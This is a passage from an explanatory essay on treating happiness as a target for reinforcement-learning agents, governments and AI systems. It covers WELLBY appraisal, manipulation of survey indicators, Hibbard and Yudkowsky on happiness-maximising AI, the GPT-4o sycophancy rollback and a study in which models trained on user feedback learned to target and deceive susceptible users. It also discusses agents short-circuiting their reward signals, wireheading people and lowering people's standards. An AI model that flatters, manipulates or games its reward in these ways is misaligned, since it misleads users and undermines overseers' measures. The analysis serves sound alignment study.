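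Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, extended these simulations. On a similar grid without poison, comparison agents still outscored reward-only agents, 2,272 to 1,859, when the food stayed in place. They then subtracted a "pain" term from the signal, equal to the agent's estimated probability of being in pain, which it inferred from whether its happiness had been below zero. When the food moved, including a version of this term modelled on chronic pain raised the reward-only agent's score from 1,587 to 4,143.

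Petrowski and Gašić describe this as a benefit of self-awareness, but the chronic version provides little support for that. Its settings make a bad experience equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so the agent cannot learn from experience whether it is in pain, and its estimate stays at about 0.78. The effect is to subtract a constant from every reward, as a fixed aspiration does, so this is better evidence for Dubey and colleagues' original finding. One of the best chronic-pain agents had negative total well-being throughout its life, returning to about zero only when it reached the food.

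### When the signal becomes the goal

An agent that tried to maximise its own happiness, in Daswani and Leike's sense, would be pursuing something other than reward and would be, in their words, "no longer a reinforcement learner". For example, suppose again that the reward rises from 10 to 12, but that agents learn this at different speeds.

| How the agent changes its value estimate | Happiness at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Discounted total over all steps |
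|---|---|---|
| Learns the new value at once | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Closes half the remaining gap at each step | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | 4 |
| Never changes its estimate | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

The total is always 4 because each new estimate adds to happiness at one step and takes the same amount away, after discounting, at the next. Only the starting estimate is left:

discounted total happiness = discounted total reward − starting estimate

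Here the total is 24 − 20 = 4. An agent can raise it by getting more reward or by starting with lower expectations. With a starting estimate of 10 instead of 20, the total would be 14, although the agent would receive no extra reward. If all steps counted equally, the agent that never learns would do best, since it gets 2 at every step, forever.

A happiness signal that guides decisions well is therefore a poor objective when added up over a lifetime. It guides decisions well because its benchmark keeps adjusting to the next decision, but this adjustment also removes lasting gains from the total. In Rayo and Becker's examples, expected happiness would be the same in a lifetime of plenty as in a lifetime of scarcity.

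Their hunter-gatherer might also try to manipulate her benchmark. If it depends mechanically on her past harvests, she can make next year's target easier to reach by picking less fruit this year, and under some conditions this would make her happier over time. If the benchmark is instead what she knows she could have picked, she gains nothing by holding back.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) is more optimistic about maximising surprise. He proposes that an agent that sets its own goals should choose those with the largest expected total of future temporal-difference errors. This total is the goal's true value minus the agent's estimate of it, so it falls to zero once the estimate is accurate. An agent that had mastered a maze would therefore move on to something new, whereas one that maximised reward might stay at the exit for ever. Gershman holds the estimate fixed while the agent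 pursues a given goal. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which action is best, so during that pursuit maximising surprise leads to the same choices as maximising reward.

Whether maximising surprise is safe therefore depends on whether the agent can manipulate its own expectations. Gershman argues that it would gain little by doing so if actual value also counts:

score = true value − (1 − α) × estimated value

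Here α is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that kept its estimates wrong by learning slowly would also choose badly, which would lower the true value. But an agent that could lower its estimate without choosing any worse would still gain from deceiving itself. For example, if α is 0.5 and the true value is 24, a correct estimate gives a score of 12, while an estimate of 4 gives 22. Gershman's proposal is theoretical, and he leaves simulations to future work.

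Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its signal directly. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They got a reward for finishing and for reducing three simulated needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. As with Daswani and Leike's happiness, most terms cancel when the rewards for reducing needs are added up, so their total can't exceed the starting level of need, 0.75.

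Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each task, the agents could have earned more total reward by finishing than by any strategy that didn't finish. The best strategies he found used the reset once or twice and still completed the task, but the agents kept acting almost at random. In one comparison, they learned the task in only 1 of 20 runs, while agents with no needs learned it in 11. So an easy way to satisfy the signal can prevent an agent from learning to finish a task, even when finishing maximises the total reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents learned the task in every run.

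## Reported happiness as a target for governments and AI systems

A government or an AI system can raise the happiness people report by improving their lives, but also by changing who answers, how they use the scale or what satisfies them. Weak versions of reported happiness as a target already exist. Britain puts a money value on a point of life satisfaction, and AI companies train chatbots partly on whether users like the replies.

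### What a point is worth

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 (range £10,000 to £16,000) in 2019 prices. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, officials chose the bottom of the range to fit the value they already put on a year of life in good health, and based the top on research into what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

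No newer official figure had appeared by June 2026. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked whether the government would update that guidance, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 version and announced no replacement, as Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records. The £15,300 in *Social impact made simpler* (2024) is the consultancy State of Life's own adjustment for inflation.

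The Treasury guidance uses two invented programmes for patients in deprived areas to show how to cost a small project. One offers eight weeks of support for £2,000 a person. The other offers twelve weeks of group activity for £550 and raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points for about three months and by 0.5 for the rest of the year. The second programme's benefit in the first year is therefore (0.7 × 3 + 0.5 × 9) ÷ 12 = 0.55 WELLBYs. The last two rows of the table apply the £13,000 value.

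| Per person, first year | Eight weeks of support | Twelve weeks of group activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £2,000 | £550 |
| WELLBYs gained | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | about £3,160 | £1,000 |
| Value of the gain | about £8,200 | £7,150 |
| Value minus cost | about £6,200 | £6,600 |

The group activity costs less than a third as much per WELLBY as the more expensive programme, but its net benefit (value minus cost) is only slightly higher. If a WELLBY were worth more than about £17,400, the more expensive programme would have the higher net benefit, because it produces slightly more WELLBYs per patient.

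Such calculations need good evidence that a project caused the change. HM Treasury has "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial projects, and it prefers market prices where a market works well. It also advises comparing results with those of other methods. In a study for the company Anglian Water, the WELLBY method put the harm from sewage flooding a home at £145,220, while a survey of what customers would pay to avoid it implied £101,500. The Treasury suggests the gap arose partly because the WELLBY method used actual floods and the survey described hypothetical ones. The £13,000 figure also had to be consistent with the evidence on income and satisfaction, so it shares some of the weakness of prices based on ratios of coefficients.

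The Green Book treats any such total as one consideration among several. Officials must also weigh risks, effects on different groups and benefits that they can't express in money. *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice*, a textbook chapter, proposes a stricter rule, under which a government would approve a policy if

discounted well-being gained ÷ discounted net cost > λ

The government would find the cut-off, λ, by trial and error. England's health service already applies a similar test to new treatments, which must cost less than about $40,000 for each year of healthy life they add. If every department had to pass such a test, its budget would depend directly on how people answered a survey.

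### Manipulating the indicator

People who depend on an indicator have a reason to influence it. Suppose 1,000 patients take part in the group activity, and each overstates their satisfaction by a tenth of a point for a year because they hope the activity will continue. That adds 100 WELLBYs, or £1.3 million, to the apparent benefit of a programme that costs £550,000.

Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, argue that economists overlook the risk of political manipulation because they imagine a government that only wants to make people happy. Real politicians want to win elections. If voters judged politicians by a happiness index, politicians could change the weights of its components or leave out prisoners, people with mental illness and people living in the country illegally. They could also decide how to treat people who don't respond, or commission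 a new index that gives a better result.

British unemployment figures in the 1980s are a precedent for how governments might treat a target for reported happiness. The government tied the headline figure to the number of people claiming benefits, then repeatedly changed the rules on who could claim. All but one of the changes reduced the figure.

Happiness surveys may be even easier to influence. If earlier questions about politics lowered life satisfaction answers as much as they lowered Gallup's ladder scores, a statistics office could create an apparent gain of 0.6 points, or £7,800 per adult per year, by moving those questions after the one on life satisfaction.

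Citizens can manipulate the indicator too. If the national government sent more money to unhappy regions, people there would have a reason to understate their happiness. Frey and Stutzer also consider courts that compensate accident victims for lost happiness. Victims who adapt quickly lose less, so a court that maximised happiness might pay them less. Victims would then have a reason to claim they were adapting slowly. The aim of maximising happiness also doesn't settle whether it would be fair to pay less to those who adapt quickly.

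These arguments don't show that happiness is a worse indicator than the alternatives, since governments have also manipulated figures for national income and public debt. In a survey of 10,000 people, someone who falsely answers 0 instead of 7 lowers the average by only 0.0007 points. The risk of distortion is greater when a small group knows that its answers will decide its own programme's future, or when a campaign persuades many people to answer the same way.

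An independent agency could run the surveys, as independent central banks set interest rates, and keep them separate from decisions about particular policies. Frey and Stutzer suggest both remedies but say nobody has tested how well they work. The agency would stop ministers from rewriting the questions, but they could still favour policies that change people's answers more than their lives.

They would rather use happiness research to choose good institutions. In Switzerland, people report more satisfaction in cantons where they have more rights to propose and vote on laws, and citizens seem to value taking part whatever the outcome. Other differences between the cantons might explain the result, but if people do value having a say, a government that made decisions for them to make them happier would remove one source of their happiness.

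### Whether envy should count

Total happiness counts the unhappiness that people feel when others do well. Suppose ten colleagues each earn £30,000 and one gets a promotion that doubles her pay. With the invented coefficients used earlier, 0.5 on own income and 0.4 on reference income, she gains 0.5 × ln(2), or 0.35 points. For each of the other nine, the average pay of their colleagues rises by a ninth, so each loses 0.4 × ln(10/9), or 0.042 points. Together they lose 0.38 points, so the promotion lowers total happiness even though nobody's pay has fallen.

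A maximiser could avoid this loss by refusing the promotion, but it would do better to grant the promotion and keep it secret, which would raise the total by 0.35. Secrecy still helps if people compare their incomes less strongly with others'. With a coefficient of 0.25 on reference income, the open promotion raises the total by 0.11 and the secret one by 0.35.

Keeping incomes secret would raise total happiness if comparison hurts lower earners more than it pleases higher earners. That seemed to be true of the university staff in California, so hiding their salaries might have raised the total. In Norway, the gains and losses from the online tax lists roughly cancelled out.

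In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should not count envy, malice and other antisocial preferences. On his view, utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, considers the same problem for machines in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes the utility of a person, Alice, who compares herself with Bob in roughly this form:

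Alice's utility = A + care × B − envy × (B − A) + pride × (A − B)

A and B stand for how well Alice's and Bob's own lives are going, apart from their feelings about each other. Collecting the terms gives B a weight of care − envy − pride. If care is 0.2, envy 0.2 and pride 0.1, that weight is −0.1, and a machine that served only Alice could serve her better by making Bob worse off.

Harsanyi's exclusion of envy is hard to apply to survey answers. A person who answers 6 doesn't say how much higher the answer would be without envy. The coefficient on other people's income is a poor guide, because it also reflects higher rents and because hope may offset part of the envy. A hedonist would add that envy hurts as much as any other pain of the same strength. Leaving envy out might also mean ignoring the distress of the Kenyan villagers whose neighbours received money when they did not.

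A better rule may be to count the distress but forbid certain ways of reducing it. A government could then give the villagers money too, but it could not deceive them or make their neighbours poorer.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making human happiness the goal of very capable AI systems. He thought that fixed laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and worried that a machine might search them for loopholes. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more capable machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and designers could add other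 measures, such as health and wealth.

Hibbard warned against reducing these values to one number, such as average happiness. If three people score 8, 7 and 3, the average is 6, and it rises to 7.5 if the unhappiest person dies. He wanted machines to care for people as a mother does for her children, valuing each one and giving the most attention to those who need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't make that mistake. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that the training examples don't determine which concept a machine learns. If the training set contains smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, then "smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile"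 both fit every label.

Even for very simple pictures, a huge number of concepts can fit the same labelled examples. A grid of nine squares, each black or white, can form 2⁹ = 512 pictures. A concept assigns yes or no to each picture, so there are 2⁵¹² possible concepts. After 100 different labelled examples, 2⁴¹² of them still fit. How the machine generalises determines which one it learns, and that may not be the one its designers intended.

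In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one algorithm. This is a fair point about terminology, but a different algorithm would still have to generalise from limited examples.

Hibbard was largely right about recognition. Current AI systems can easily tell a happy person from a drawing of a smile. But a machine that can make this distinction may still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the machine has exactly the right concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the machine seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

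By 2008 Hibbard had changed the goal to people's long-term life satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that this goal would fail too, because the machine could get more reinforcement by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot after that. His concession is more important than the earlier dispute because the problem it describes would arise even if the machine correctly recognised satisfaction.

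### Better targets and how they fail

Yudkowsky, in *Happiness maximizer*, notes that discussions of AI systems that maximize happiness tend to move the target from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness and finally to "true happiness". Each change rules out some bad ways of reaching the target but leaves others.

| Target | How to raise it without making lives better |
|---|---|
| Smiles | Make pictures of smiles, or fix people's expressions |
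| Survey answers | Reorder the questions, leave out unhappy people, or press people to give high numbers |
| Brain states | Stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly |
| Considered life satisfaction | Persuade people to expect less, or change what satisfies them |

Stimulating reward directly is known as wireheading, after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. It can produce real pleasure, so a hedonist can't object that the happiness is false. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine would probably refuse wireheading for the same reasons.

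In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin examines a more careful version of this target, in which an AI system promotes whatever a person's brain is innately disposed to treat as rewarding. This has some appeal, because a life with a lot of such reward might include food, good relationships and little physical pain. If progress in learning is rewarding, it would also include knowledge and skill.

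But the reward signal arises inside the brain, after a person infers from sights, tastes and other sensations that something good has happened. Stimulating the brain in the right place could produce the same signal without friends, food or learning. Butlin adds that people seem to learn values through several systems, so they may have no single reward function for a machine to promote.

Asking people for a considered judgement of their whole lives avoids some of these problems, because they can take into account whatever they value. But their judgement depends on their standards as well as their circumstances. In the earlier model, someone with circumstances of 8 and a standard of 2 reports a satisfaction of 6. Suppose better housing would raise her circumstances by one point for £5,000, while a persuasive chatbot could lower her standard by one point for £50. Either would raise her answer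 to 7, so a system that maximised satisfaction per pound would choose the chatbot, even though it would leave her circumstances unchanged.

A ban on every change in people's standards would be too strict. A good therapist may help someone stop judging herself by an impossible ideal, and education changes what people want. One possible test is whether the person would approve of the change beforehand if she understood how it worked. This test would rule out most secret persuasion, but it would still allow a system to change her standards if it first persuaded her to approve.

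### The case for a well-being function

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has a section, *Happiness*, on whether AI systems should use a well-being function, a rule that scores each possible action by its effect on human well-being. The argument in favour is that people often choose badly for themselves, and that a system that ignores well-being can do obvious harm. For example, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. A system that estimated the consequences even crudely could have rejected that idea.

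Researchers have trained models to estimate the pleasantness of situations described in text. One model gives −4.6 to pulling a lever so that a train hits one person, and −7.9 to letting it hit three. The textbook suggests a value of −6 for touching the coin to the prongs. If that figure were on the same scale, touching the coin to the prongs would be rated worse than diverting a train into someone. The −6 may be only an illustration, but a model trained on how pleasant a situation sounds won't necessarily give the right weight to a stranger's death.

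A complete function would be far harder to build. Its designers would have to decide how much present pain to accept for future happiness, how much weight to give future people, and what risks to take. The textbook cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments, and the function would have to cover billions of lives.

*Happiness* also describes a more modest use as an "artificial conscience". The agent keeps its ordinary goal, but a separate model estimates the effect of each action on well-being and applies a penalty if the estimate is too low:

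adjusted score = original score − penalty, if estimated well-being is below a threshold

Suppose an assistant gives the coin challenge a score of 10 and a harmless riddle a score of 7. A penalty of 5 lowers the coin challenge's score to 5, so the assistant chooses the riddle. If the coin challenge had originally scored 13, the penalty would have lowered its score only to 8, and the assistant would still have chosen it.

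The agent gets no credit for raising well-being above the threshold, so it gains nothing from wireheading people. It would still benefit from misleading the model that estimates well-being, but only about actions that would otherwise fall below the threshold.

The textbook's main objection to making happiness the only goal is that a powerful AI system might wirehead humanity. It considers adding friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy to the list of goods, with autonomy limiting what anyone may do to a person for her own benefit. But it questions whether the other goods are separate if they count only when they leave people happy and free to choose.

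### Training on approval

No company has built a system that maximises human happiness, but many that make chatbots train them partly on whether people like the chatbots' answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

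OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of those that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

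Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9.

| Weight on main signal and on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training on the second set of weights would make the model more flattering, although users' ratings still count for less than half.

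Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company has since promised to test for flattery and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the figures look good.

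The episode shows that approval can rise while the quality of advice falls, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Experiments provide more direct evidence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with the rest, so an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal the manipulation.

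People can also like an answer without being better off for it. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites a study that found, according to its title, that people readily follow AI's personal advice "but it does not improve their well-being". In 2025 MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial with 981 people that varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what people discussed with it. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonely or loneliness led them to use it more.

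### Whether AI can predict life satisfaction

An AI system that promoted well-being would need to know what affects it. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict people's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were given information about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their income, health and marital status. Their average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

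The regression had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on other answers to the same survey. If the random noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, as estimated earlier, even someone who knew each person's true satisfaction would mispredict their answers by about 0.9 points on average.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than their size. The models did worst with people who rated their lives 4 or lower, the people policymakers concerned with well-being would most want to help. They underestimated the importance of income and of feeling free, and overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They also missed most of the differences between countries. After adjustment for people's circumstances, national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of half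 a point or less.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested how the models generalise. They gave the models made-up research linking absurd experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, to higher or lower satisfaction. They then asked about experiences whose descriptions lay between the two. Three of the four models changed their predictions gradually as the wording changed. A system that chose actions based on such predictions might therefore prefer an action because of how someone had described it.

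These were small or older models. In September 2026, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their predictions still varied much less than people's real answers but largely preserved the relation between well-being and socioeconomic circumstances.

Some of that compression would occur even with perfect predictions, because the researchers asked for each person's most likely answer. If 40% of people with a certain profile answer 8, 35% answer 7 and 25% answer 3, the correct prediction is 8 for all of them. The predictions then don't vary even though the real answers do, and the prediction for the unhappiest quarter is five points too high.

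Language models may be better at predicting choices. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* compared Americans' choices between pairs of life stories with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. The model could achieve this by choosing what most people prefer, without understanding individuals. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always chooses it is right 70% of the time, while two people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). People also knowingly give up happiness for other things, so predicting their choices is not the same as predicting their happiness.

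Even a predictor with small errors can fail once a system uses it as a target. Suppose a system compares 1,000 policies, all of which would lead to an average satisfaction of 6. If its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 9.2. The system will choose that policy, but average satisfaction will still be 6. The gap between estimated and actual satisfaction grows as the system compares more policies, because it has more chances to find a large error.

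### Using happiness without maximising it

One response is to use several measures. A policy that raises life satisfaction but leaves pain, health and friendship unchanged deserves more suspicion than one that improves them all. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but not impossible, since one trick may affect several survey answers. Someone also has to choose how to weight the measures in an index, and a government could manipulate the index through that choice.

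In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Suppose such a machine assigns a 60% probability to people caring only about feeling good, and 40% to their also caring about living in the real world. It could put them in a pleasant simulation, worth +10 in the first case and −20 in the second, or make an ordinary improvement worth +2 in both.

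| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Uses the simulation | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Makes the ordinary improvement | +2 |
| Asks first, then does what suits the answer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = +6.8, minus the cost of asking |

A machine that was certain people cared only about feelings would use the simulation without asking. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask, provided it considers the right possibilities and can't gain by influencing the answer. Butlin adds that people value things in several ways, including through their choices, considered judgements and capacity for pleasure. A machine that learns from people's behaviour still needs to know which of these it is trying to learn.

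Designers could forbid a system to use methods that people already agree are unacceptable, such as deceiving people, altering their brains without consent or influencing the survey that measures its success. Such rules don't require a complete theory of well-being, but a capable system may find a method that nobody thought to forbid, a difficulty Hibbard saw in laws for robots. Rules therefore work better for a system that isn't also searching for the highest possible score.

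Governments and companies can also treat happiness as evidence about people's lives without making it the goal. Benjamin and colleagues think economists can learn something about people's preferences from survey answers, but that using the answers in policy will probably require more data and research. In a later paper, Stutzer recommends using well-being research to identify social problems and compare possible solutions, while leaving the decision to democratic debate.

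An official who treats happiness as evidence would ask why patients on the group programme report more satisfaction, check whether they also see their doctors less often, and survey them again after the funding decision. In April 2025, users liked OpenAI's new model but some of the company's testers did not. OpenAI could similarly have delayed the release until it knew why they disagreed.
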